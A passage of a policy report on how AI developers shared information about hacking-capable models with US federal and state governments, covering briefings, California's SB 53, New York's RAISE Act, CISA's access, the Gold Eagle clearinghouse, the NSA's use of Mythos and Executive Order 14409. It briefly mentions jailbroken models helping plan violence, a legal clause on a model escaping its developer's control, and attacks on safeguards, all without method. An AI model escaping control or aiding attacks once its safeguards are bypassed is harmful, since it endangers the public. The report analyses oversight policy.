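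A demonstration of a permissive model can also mislead people about its skill. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a successor to the model shown in April, mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. In one example, a user asks the model to exploit a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to run a harmless command on a live test server. GPT-5.5 declines, even for a user with Trusted Access, and offers to check for vulnerable software versions instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber breaks into the server and returns the result. An official who watched both might conclude that GPT-5.5-Cyber was the better hacker, but the example shows only that it carried out a request that GPT-5.5 refused.

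The April event was partly meant to recruit users for Trusted Access for Cyber, and OpenAI was working with agencies to decide who would get the model. Its first sessions with Five Eyes members that week were also meant to vet them and sign them up. Counting these sessions as warnings would exaggerate how much notice governments had of the model.

### Briefings in Congress

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions on the same Thursday. A committee aide told Axios (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*) that the companies discussed their recent models and the implications for critical infrastructure. The sessions also touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week,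 as well as the White House. Anthropic described its session as part of its regular briefings for congressional staff.

These briefings were for staff, who prepare questions and draft legislation but do not vote. In mid-May, Anthropic executives directly briefed members of the same committee on Mythos's ability to find software flaws, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

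Some of the committee's most alarmed public comments concern a different session, held in the same week as the staff briefings. Members saw how people could use jailbroken models, whose guardrails have been bypassed, to help with a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger said afterwards that what he had seen was "very scary". He was reacting to the jailbreaking session, so his comment is not evidence of what the two companies had told staff about hacking.

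Congress can question and fund the agencies that defend federal networks, and it can change the law. In a letter published by Rep. Latta's office, lawmakers asked ONCD to bring government and industry together to plan for the large number of flaws that AI systems would report. They also wanted a larger number of trusted defenders to have controlled access to the tools, and advice on whether the government should help software makers confirm and repair flaws. The letter uses Anthropic's public announcement of Mythos Preview as its example, so it is not evidence that a private briefing prompted the request. It does show that some lawmakers considered both the model and the repair work a federal problem.

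### CISA's wait for access

According to Anthropic, CISA knew about Mythos Preview before 7 April. In April two sources told Axios that the agency still did not have the model, although more than 40 organisations did and the NSA was among those using it. Without the model, CISA could tell power companies, banks and water utilities what Anthropic had said, but could not itself test Mythos on their software.

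Nobody has publicly established why CISA had to wait. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, joined early ONCD-led calls with technology companies, but one source said he had little influence on the process. An industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". These accounts suggest that the weakened agency was less able to press for access, but they do not show that anyone refused a request from it.

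Other agencies were also waiting. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) cites five people who said many federal technology leaders had complained privately about ONCD. One described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic while companies were free to use the model. Another said, "Nobody briefed us on [Mythos]".

Taken literally, that last complaint is hard to reconcile with the sessions Anthropic had held for agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May. But the same person then complained of "zero communication on the topic from ONCD", which suggests that the missing briefing was the White House's. Anthropic could explain what Mythos did and how to defend against similar models, but it could not tell officials whether their agencies were allowed to use Mythos, which networks to scan first or who would pay for the repairs.

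Some of the chief information officers wanted the model, and others wanted instructions on using it. A fourth source warned that Mythos was no "magical silver bullet", since an agency would still have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it. The same source said ONCD had itself lobbied for wider access in some cases. Another person, who had spoken with at least three of the officers, said several were already arranging with industry to hear about vulnerabilities sooner and install fixes faster. Those steps would help even if the officers never received Mythos.

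Part of the difficulty may come from ONCD's legal position. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, argues that Congress gave the national cyber director a coordinating role with few powers of his own, so the job depends heavily on the president's confidence. He recommends a law giving the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy. This could settle who answers an agency's questions about a model, but it would not by itself produce staff who know how to use one. Frazier also calls for more investment in the office's expertise.

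In early June officials were discussing whether CISA should use Mythos to scan other agencies' networks, starting with flaws visible from the internet. A White House official said CISA's access was "imminent", according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). The following week Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reported that the agency had received the model about a week earlier, roughly two months after the limited release. A US official said ONCD had not yet set clear rules for the model's use.

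The June account relies on two unnamed sources, and the phrase "full access" leaves unclear how many staff had accounts or whether they had begun scanning. CISA had been briefed on the model and then given access to it, but still lacked instructions on what to do with it. Anthropic could provide the briefing on its own, but access required an agreement between the company and the government, and the instructions had to come from the White House.

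### What reached the states

State governments run hospitals, benefit systems and election databases, and they oversee many of the utilities that an intruder might attack. On the public record, developers have told states less than they have told federal agencies. Axios reported that OpenAI briefed state governments in April and was working to get them access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios named no states, and OpenAI's work on access doesn't show that any state had the model.

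California's first detailed public account of Mythos seems to have relied on published material. On 28 April the California Cybersecurity Integration Center issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), marked for unrestricted sharing. It lists as its sources Anthropic's published account of the model, material from two security companies and a Reuters story. It dates the limited release to 14 April, a week after it happened. Nothing in the bulletin would have required a private briefing, though the state may have received one.

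The centre warned state bodies that they would have less time to find exposed systems and install urgent fixes. It advised them to immediately change default passwords, require a second proof of identity at login and protect administrators' accounts. Within 30 to 90 days, it wanted them to speed up patching, divide their networks so that an intruder could not move freely, and examine their dependence on outside suppliers. This advice is also sound against human attackers, and a state did not need early knowledge of Mythos to give it. An earlier warning would have been most useful for slower work such as patching, which the centre noted is often delayed in public bodies because taking a system offline can have serious consequences for the public.

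The executive order that Trump signed in June was a reduced version of an earlier draft. According to Frazier, that draft would have had federal agencies send resources and expertise to public and private bodies especially exposed to AI-enabled threats. The public bodies could have included states and cities. Such help would strengthen a state's defences, but federal officials would decide what the state needed to know about the model behind the threat.

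### What California's SB 53 requires

California can also obtain information through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

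The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". In California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- it gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
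- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

California's legal definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's help to a human with weapons of mass destruction, but it includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. Suppose a criminal gang uses Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, to attack a hospital network. If gang members direct each step, the attack does not fit the cyberattack clause, however much damage it does. If they give Heron a target and leave it to work, the attack fits the clause, provided the damage is large enough. OpenAI's High rating includes models that help a skilled intruder, so a developer could give a model that rating without having found a catastrophic cyber risk under the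 law. A model that can plan and complete a whole attack, as OpenAI's second route to Critical requires, comes much closer to the legal definition.

A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The law does not entitle the office to the model or the underlying test data. Because internal use includes staff running an unreleased model, the summaries could give the state early notice of a dangerous model, but a developer may release the model before the summary is due. For example, if a developer files at the end of each quarter, starts using a model internally on 5 April and releases it on 10 June, the summary is not due until 30 June, 20 days after the release.

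By the time a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so everyone gets this information at once. A limited release like that of Mythos Preview probably counts as deployment, because the law exempts only access given primarily to develop or evaluate a model, and Glasswing's members received Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. The developer may remove details that would endanger its trade secrets, its own security, public safety or national security, and for cyber capability those could be the details that state defenders most want.

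Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Discovering that a model is very good at hacking does not count as an incident. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, qualifies under the clause on theft only if someone dies or is hurt. In April three people gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside supplier's systems, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which learned of it from published reports. Without an injury or catastrophic harm, Anthropic probably had no duty to report it to the state.

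The state keeps these filings confidential. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs developers to a secure portal for submitting them, and the law exempts the filings from public records requests. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the quarterly summaries on internal use. California may share incident reports with the federal government, the legislature or other state agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. A state analyst who writes warnings for hospitals may therefore never see them.

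From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law*. The office can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. The statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows this even if the federal standard does not require a report to California. If the office did so, developers could meet their legal duty without telling the state about an incident.

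### What New York adds from 2027

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Both laws require large developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

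New York's main addition for officials who need prompt warning is a shorter deadline. Developers must notify the state within 72 hours of identifying a qualifying safety incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. California allows 15 days. A fast-moving intrusion could be over by then, while a report after three days might still help other organisations block it. However, a developer may know little about the cause after three days and have to correct its first account.

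The act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers, who will help pay for oversight. Pozza and colleagues note that this office can write rules, so it could ask for clearer information as models change. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves out the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Without audits, the office will depend more on what developers choose to measure. Davis Polk points out that the office may also accept federal incident-reporting rules as an alternative. New York could therefore lose direct notice of incidents, as California could.

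### A briefing compared with a filing

| | Voluntary briefing | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that officials will hear | The developer | State law | State law |
| When they hear | Whenever the developer chooses, sometimes before release | Internal-use summaries every three months by default; incidents within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours |
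| Who receives the information | Officials the developer selects | Office of Emergency Services | The state, with an oversight office in its financial regulator |
| What happens if the developer stays silent | No penalty | Civil penalty, which the attorney general can seek | Enforcement by the attorney general or the oversight office |

A briefing can be more useful to a defender than a filing. Anthropic could tell CISA about Mythos before release, cover attacks in which a human uses the model, and answer questions, all of which would have been hard to do in a quarterly summary under SB 53. But Anthropic decided whether to hold the briefing, whom to invite and which results to present. A developer on bad terms with a government, or in a hurry to launch, could skip the briefing.

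A filing depends less on developers' goodwill than a briefing does. Every developer above the law's thresholds must provide the same information, and officials can compare each quarter's summary with the last. But lawmakers had to define in advance what developers must report, and their definition leaves out much of the hacking help that worried officials in 2026. A state that wants early warning about cyber capability would do better with both, using the filings as a minimum and asking developers for briefings on models that help human attackers.

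SB 53 may also affect what developers say in private. It forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban is not limited to written filings, so it could apply to a presentation for state officials. It would cover only risks that meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor would need a record of what the developer had said.

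### Whether the briefings are marketing

Some federal officials suspected Anthropic of using fear to win influence. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one accused the company of "fear tactics" and said it was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and that this was working. Anthropic had a lot to gain, because Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its products during the dispute with the Pentagon, and an alarming model gave them a reason to talk to the company again. Anthropic also stood to earn money from Mythos Preview, which it priced at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens beyond the free credits it gave Glasswing's members.

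Anthropic said it gave the early briefings to bring government "into the loop" on what the model could do, where the risks lay and how the company was managing them. It could also have had a commercial motive, since a company can profit from a sincere warning. Such a motive would be a reason for officials to check the company's claims more carefully, but it wouldn't establish whether they were true.

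Some of Anthropic's claims have held up better than others. UK AISI's tests in April supported the basic claim, since Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also told Platformer that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". He had no listed role in the programme, but he worked for a security company and so had his own interest in the subject. The leaked draft's claim that Mythos was far ahead of every rival has held up less well, since GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April, matched the first Mythos checkpoint on The Last Ones. The forecast of more large-scale attacks in 2026 is the hardest to assess, because nobody can tell from testing a model how many people will misuse it.

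Anthropic did not always exaggerate. At a conference in mid-April, Clark said Mythos was ahead of the curve but not a "special model", according to Fortune (2026). A company concerned only with selling a unique product would have little reason to say this. But the remark also supports the argument that governments should act quickly, because it implies that other developers will soon have similar models. Anthropic also gave up some sales by withholding Mythos Preview from the public, although scarcity may have made the model more attractive to the organisations that could get it.

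OpenAI's April event was closer to ordinary marketing, though a demonstration can still be useful to an agency that is choosing a tool.

Barbaccia, the federal CIO, was cautious about Mythos even while he prepared for agencies to use it. He told CyberScoop on 28 April that he had seen only laboratory evaluations of the model (*Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic's Mythos despite planned rollout*, 2026). He expected it to make a novice attacker more efficient, but said "the jury is still out" on how it would perform against networks with alarms and human defenders. He also said that no federal agency had deployed it. This is hard to reconcile with reports that the NSA was using Mythos, unless he was distinguishing deployment from testing or speaking only of civilian agencies.

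## What governments use early knowledge for

A ministry can start preparing repairs once it hears that a new model can break into widely used systems, but an intelligence agency that wants to use the model against a foreign network needs the model itself. Officials also use early knowledge to help choose a model's first users, advise its developer on safeguards and decide what to buy, all of which require more than a warning.

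### Time to repair

The policy argument for early warning is older than Mythos. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts to propose a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities to the US government. The system follows a cybersecurity custom in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix. A developer that discovered a dangerous capability would tell a government coordinator, who would judge its seriousness and alert the agencies able to respond. CISA would lead the response to hacking capabilities.

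They argue that such a warning helps only if attackers do not yet know about the capability or cannot yet get a model that has it. In their example, a developer notices partway through training that a model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the finding, the developer tightens its security, and federal agencies use the model to find flaws and get them repaired. A year later, an adversary builds an equally capable model but achieves little with it.

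That example depends on the government acting quickly and the adversary taking a long time to catch up. In 2026, CISA waited about two months after Mythos Preview's limited release to get access to it. Within weeks of that release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched the first Mythos checkpoint on The Last Ones. OpenAI is not an adversary, and GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but the gap between leading developers was much shorter than a year.

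One response is to warn governments sooner. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, found that developers often shared information about capabilities only when they released a model, and sometimes later. OpenAI, for example, published its safety report on GPT-4o 86 days after the release. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For hacking, these might include reading unfamiliar code and recognising a flaw in it. A developer would tell a body such as CAISI or UK AISI as soon as it found one of these skills in its own tests.

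The earliest signs are also the least specific. Reading unfamiliar code well makes a model a good programming assistant, so an institute that received a report each time a model improved at this skill would get many alarms and learn little from most of them. A report that a model can chain several exploits together is much more informative but leaves less time to act. Pistillo and Stix propose arranging the skills on a scale that leads up to an agreed danger threshold. Officials would still have to decide how far along the scale a model must be before they ask power companies to spend money.

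A summary can be enough for this purpose. The energy ministry that was only briefed on Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, could still schedule the shutdowns its power stations will need for repairs.

### When notice shortens exposure

Whether notice helps depends on how long the repairs take and how soon attackers get a comparable tool. Suppose Heron's developer tells the government about the model N days before release. Power companies need P days to find and repair the flaws it could exploit, and a rival makes a similar model available to attackers L days after Heron's release. If the companies start work when they hear the news, then:

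- without notice, they are exposed for P − L days;
- with notice, they are exposed for P − L − N days.

A negative answer counts as zero because it means the companies finish before the attackers have the tool. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Notice (N) | Repair time (P) | Rival's lag (L) | Exposure without notice | Exposure with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120 days | 60 days | 60 days | 30 days |
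| 90 days | 120 days | 60 days | 60 days | None |
| 30 days | 50 days | 60 days | None | None |
| 30 days | 120 days | 0 days | 120 days | 90 days |
| 30 days | 400 days | 60 days | 340 days | 310 days |

Notice shortens exposure only when repairs would take longer than the rival's lag. In the third row, the companies would finish in time even without notice. In the last row, which might describe old industrial equipment, a month's warning hardly matters, and the operator would do better to disconnect the equipment from the internet. The fourth row shows what happens if attackers can get round Heron's safeguards on the day of its release. Stronger safeguards would lengthen the lag, and so would partly substitute for notice.

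The formula assumes that the companies can use every day of notice. Suppose they have only a summary and can do just 20 of the 120 days' work, such as listing equipment and booking shutdowns, before anyone has run Heron to find the flaws. In the first row, 30 days' notice would then save 20 days and leave 40 days of exposure. Access to the model would save the other ten days.

Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that attackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. It also cites the security company Mandiant's finding that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. A month's notice about a model is therefore most useful to an organisation that uses that time to speed up all its patching.

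### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Infrastructure operators such as water utilities need to know about a software flaw before they can repair it. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the voluntary participation of the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. The Treasury's clearinghouse collects reports about software flaws, unlike the "clearinghouse" described by O'Brien and colleagues, which would collect reports about what AI models can do.

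The administration announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities. CISA gave more detail in August, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Gold Eagle's software checks incoming reports and merges duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's disclosure standards become cases in VINCE, an existing platform through which specialists at Carnegie Mellon University contact the maker of the vulnerable software. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix a vulnerability.

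It is unclear how much Gold Eagle has achieved. The launch statement gives no number of flaws received or fixed, and the White House declined to name the companies taking part, although Anthropic has said it will take part. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon team lacked the analysts for a programme of this size and that, without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. She also doubted that Gold Eagle could prevent duplicate searches, since researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first.

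Both saw some value in it. The government knows which industries hostile states and criminals are targeting, so it can tell a software maker which of a hundred flaws to fix first. Alex Stamos preferred to rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this job. One argument in the Treasury's favour was that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Moussouris pointed out that the people who report and repair flaws have built decades of trust with the Carnegie Mellon team and also work with CISA, while the Treasury has no such relationships.

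Companies may also hesitate for legal reasons. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted in July that the law's core protections ran only until 30 September. If Congress let them lapse, lawyers would have good reason to advise companies against sharing their findings.

### Early users, safeguards and purchases

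Officials who help to choose a model's first users need to know which systems it is good at attacking and who depends on them. If Heron is good at breaking into hospital software but poor at attacking power station controls, the makers of hospital software should get it early. One maker's repairs could protect hundreds of hospitals, while a small hospital that ran Heron might receive a list of flaws it had no staff to deal with. The developer can describe the model's strengths in a detailed briefing, and the government often knows who depends on the vulnerable systems. An administration official told Axios that the Department of Energy wanted Anthropic's tools because it was worried about Chinese attacks on the electric grid.

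Under Executive Order 14409, developers and the government choose these "trusted partners" together, after the government has had its own access for up to 30 days. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". However, American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* reported that the government had not named the covered models. A community bank therefore could not tell which model it might be offered or start training staff to use it.

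Government experts advising on safeguards need to know more than what the model can do. An official who hears only that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get round its safeguards cannot tell whether the other 8.5% produced harmless fragments or working exploits. To recommend a particular filter, the experts need to see the failures and preferably run their own attacks on the safeguards. They also need results from a version with the safeguards removed, because a filter that fails one time in twelve matters much more on a model that can take over a whole network. They have to do this work before release for the developer to act on their advice in time.

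An agency buying a model can usually wait until the product is finished. It needs a trial on its own systems, a price and the terms of use, all of which are more useful at that stage. The terms can matter as much as the model's capabilities, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

### The NSA and the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

The dispute began in early 2026, during negotiations over a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which put it in the same broad category as the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked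 one version of the label. In April an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon's blacklist stand.

That same month, two sources told Axios that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview. One said the model was also being used more widely within the department. Meanwhile, government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

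The two positions can be partly reconciled. Some defence officials objected that Anthropic might be unavailable when the military needed it, and an agency can search its own code with a tool it would not rely on in a war. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* also reports that the ban exempted supply to the NSA. But the exemption weakens any claim that the company's software is itself dangerous, because the NSA protects some of the government's most sensitive networks.

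The NSA seems to have started with defence. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) describes the agency running Mythos on its own systems and then looking for flaws in Microsoft's. In late June, Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA's Most Sensitive Systems 'in Hours'* (2026) relayed reports that these tests had found several vulnerabilities in the NSA's own defences, though "hacked" is misleading because the agency was testing itself.

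The Financial Times reported in June that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos and advise on its use, including for offensive operations. A person close to the arrangement told the newspaper that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. TechSpot, Curry and The Decoder all rely on this one report but differ on how far the work had gone. The Decoder says the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, while Curry says it was exploring the idea. TechSpot adds that it was unclear whether Mythos had been used in a live campaign or whether Anthropic's staff were helping with one. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

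If the report is right, it shows that an offensive user needs much more than a defensive planner does. To break into a foreign network, the NSA needs Mythos itself, not just a summary of its abilities. The model must have few enough safeguards that it will write exploits, and the agency needs people who can adapt it to a particular target. The agency would also want to run the model where outsiders cannot see the queries, since these could reveal which systems it was studying. Foreign hacking is not one of the two uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, so the company could support it without giving up either limit. But the published terms of Anthropic's access programme do not cover foreign hacking, and nobody has published the terms that applied to the NSA.

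### Repairing a flaw or keeping it

Suppose the NSA uses Mythos to find a flaw in a router that both American hospitals and a foreign army use. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the hospitals become safer and the army's network becomes harder to enter. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can read the army's messages, but anyone else who finds the flaw can attack the hospitals.

The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its current charter in 2017, and it works roughly as follows:

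1. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies in the process. Those with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object.
3. If the agencies cannot settle an objection, it goes to the Equities Review Board, whose members include the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce departments as well as the CIA and the Pentagon.
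4. The government tells the manufacturer, or keeps the flaw secret and reconsiders the decision every year.

The officials weigh the flaw's value for intelligence against how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. Under the charter, agreements with private companies or foreign partners may also restrict what the government can disclose.

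Frontier models change two of these judgements. A secret flaw is useful only while others fail to find it, and more people can now look. As an invented example, if the chance of someone else finding it rises from 5% to 40% a year, the chance that it stays secret for two years falls from 90% to 36%. This strengthens the case for disclosure. The number of flaws also grows. If the board spent half an hour discussing each of 2,000 flaws, it would need 1,000 hours. Officials would have to settle most cases by general rules, and a rule such as "disclose unless an agency objects" would lead to very different results from its opposite.

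The Treasury must consult the NSA and other agencies in forming the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, but Executive Order 14409 contains no rule on whether the NSA may exploit a flaw that a company reports there. A company that suspects the NSA might do so has reason to report the flaw elsewhere.

The case for having one agency both protect networks and break into them rests largely on expertise. The two jobs require the same scarce people, and someone who attacks foreign networks knows which defences are hard to get past. An agency that sees an adversary exploiting a flaw can also warn defenders at home without first asking another agency for the information. According to Mail.ru's *СМИ*, a source close to Anthropic went further, telling the Financial Times that building a good offence is the best way to build a good defence.

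Critics of the arrangement worry that agencies have an incentive to keep flaws secret. An agency gets credit for the intelligence a secret flaw provides every week, while the harm falls on hospitals and companies, perhaps years later. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the NSA. Attackers then used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many users had not installed it, and an earlier disclosure would have given them more time to do so.

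In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive directorates in 2016, then created a new Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019. A full split would make it easier for companies to trust the defenders, but the defenders would have to rely on the NSA to tell them what it knew. Keeping the experts together and having people outside the agency decide whether to disclose each flaw may be a stronger reform. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process partly does this, though the NSA still runs its secretariat.

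Early access to a model intensifies the conflict between defence and offence. Defenders benefit when more organisations have Mythos and fix the vulnerabilities it finds. But each fix may also remove a vulnerability that the NSA could have exploited, so the agency's offensive side has a reason to prefer that few others have the model.

### How sharing can leak

Developers told O'Brien and colleagues that they feared information they shared with the government might leak. An attacker's gain from a leak depends on what the recipient held. A rival who sees a leaked summary learns that a capability is possible. An intruder with a stolen login can use the model until the developer notices, while a thief with stolen weights can run it indefinitely. Attackers can use a leaked list of unrepaired flaws immediately, without a model. Moussouris warned that Gold Eagle's store of such flaws would be a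 "juicy target", since an intruder could get from one place what would otherwise require attacks on more than a thousand projects and companies.

The April 2026 breach of Mythos Preview gave unauthorized access to the model through an outside supplier's systems. According to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, Anthropic revoked the access and reported no other problems with its controls. The Center concluded that vendor portals and preview systems are part of the risk when a developer shares such a model. No government recipient is known to have been involved. Still, the breach shows that vetting each recipient is not enough if a supplier's systems also give access to the model, and government agencies have many suppliers.

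In the earlier timeline, with 30 days' notice, 120 days of repairs and a rival 60 days behind, sharing cuts exposure from 60 days to 30. But if a thief takes the model itself from a recipient on the first day of notice, exposure lasts for all 120 days of repairs. If the probability of such a theft is p, expected exposure with sharing is 30(1 − p) + 120p days, which exceeds the 60 days without sharing when p is above one third. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of losing the model, the chance of at least one theft among 20 recipients is about 33%, which removes almost all the benefit of sharing.

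This is close to a worst case. Most recipients get an account, not the weights, and Anthropic could cut off the April intruders as soon as it knew about them. Extra recipients may also find and repair flaws faster, which the calculation leaves out. Withholding information from governments doesn't guarantee secrecy either, since the first public leak about Mythos came from Anthropic's own publishing system.

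Pistillo and Stix recommend stricter protection as a capability approaches a dangerous level, including security clearances and classification where necessary. They also cite the "tearline" used by intelligence agencies, a part of a secret report that officials can pass on without revealing its sources or methods. A tearline about Heron could tell a power company which systems to check and by when. The company would not need to know which model had found the flaws or how to exploit them, so anyone who broke into its email would learn much less.

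## The United States' pre-release review under Executive Order 14409

Officials who are only briefed on a model have to rely on the developer's account of it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, lets developers voluntarily submit unreleased models to a government review led by the NSA. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It required companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights, but not to hand over the model. In October 2024 a Biden national security memorandum told the NSA to develop rapid, classified tests of how far AI models could help with offensive cyber operations. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his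 first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the compulsory reports. His 2026 order, like the memorandum, provides for classified testing by the NSA.

### From 90 days to 30

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, had suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea. Reports differ on the drafts that followed. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says an early draft would have made the review mandatory, while Gizmodo described a voluntary framework with a 90-day window. They may have been describing different drafts. Trump then postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that the policy could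 dull America's technological edge, as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Less than two weeks later, he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer". He argued that developers could fit 30 days around their other preparations without delaying a release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The shorter period may leave defenders more exposed. In the earlier example, 90 days' notice removed the power companies' exposure, while 30 days' notice only halved it. The difference would be smaller if officials kept the information to themselves, because the companies could not start work until someone told them.

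### The text of section 3

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework, in consultation with ONCD, the president's science adviser and NIST. The benchmark tests a model's advanced cyber capabilities and has a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the director of CISA and others. The text the White House published contains no score or list of dangerous skills.

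Sacks wrote that the framework should apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability, not to minor new versions. The order contains no such limit. If the threshold is a fixed level of skill, nearly every successor to a covered model will also be covered, whereas Sacks's reading would exempt many of them. The distinction can be hard to draw. GPT-6.2 Astra's name suggests a minor update, but the model was far faster than GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range.

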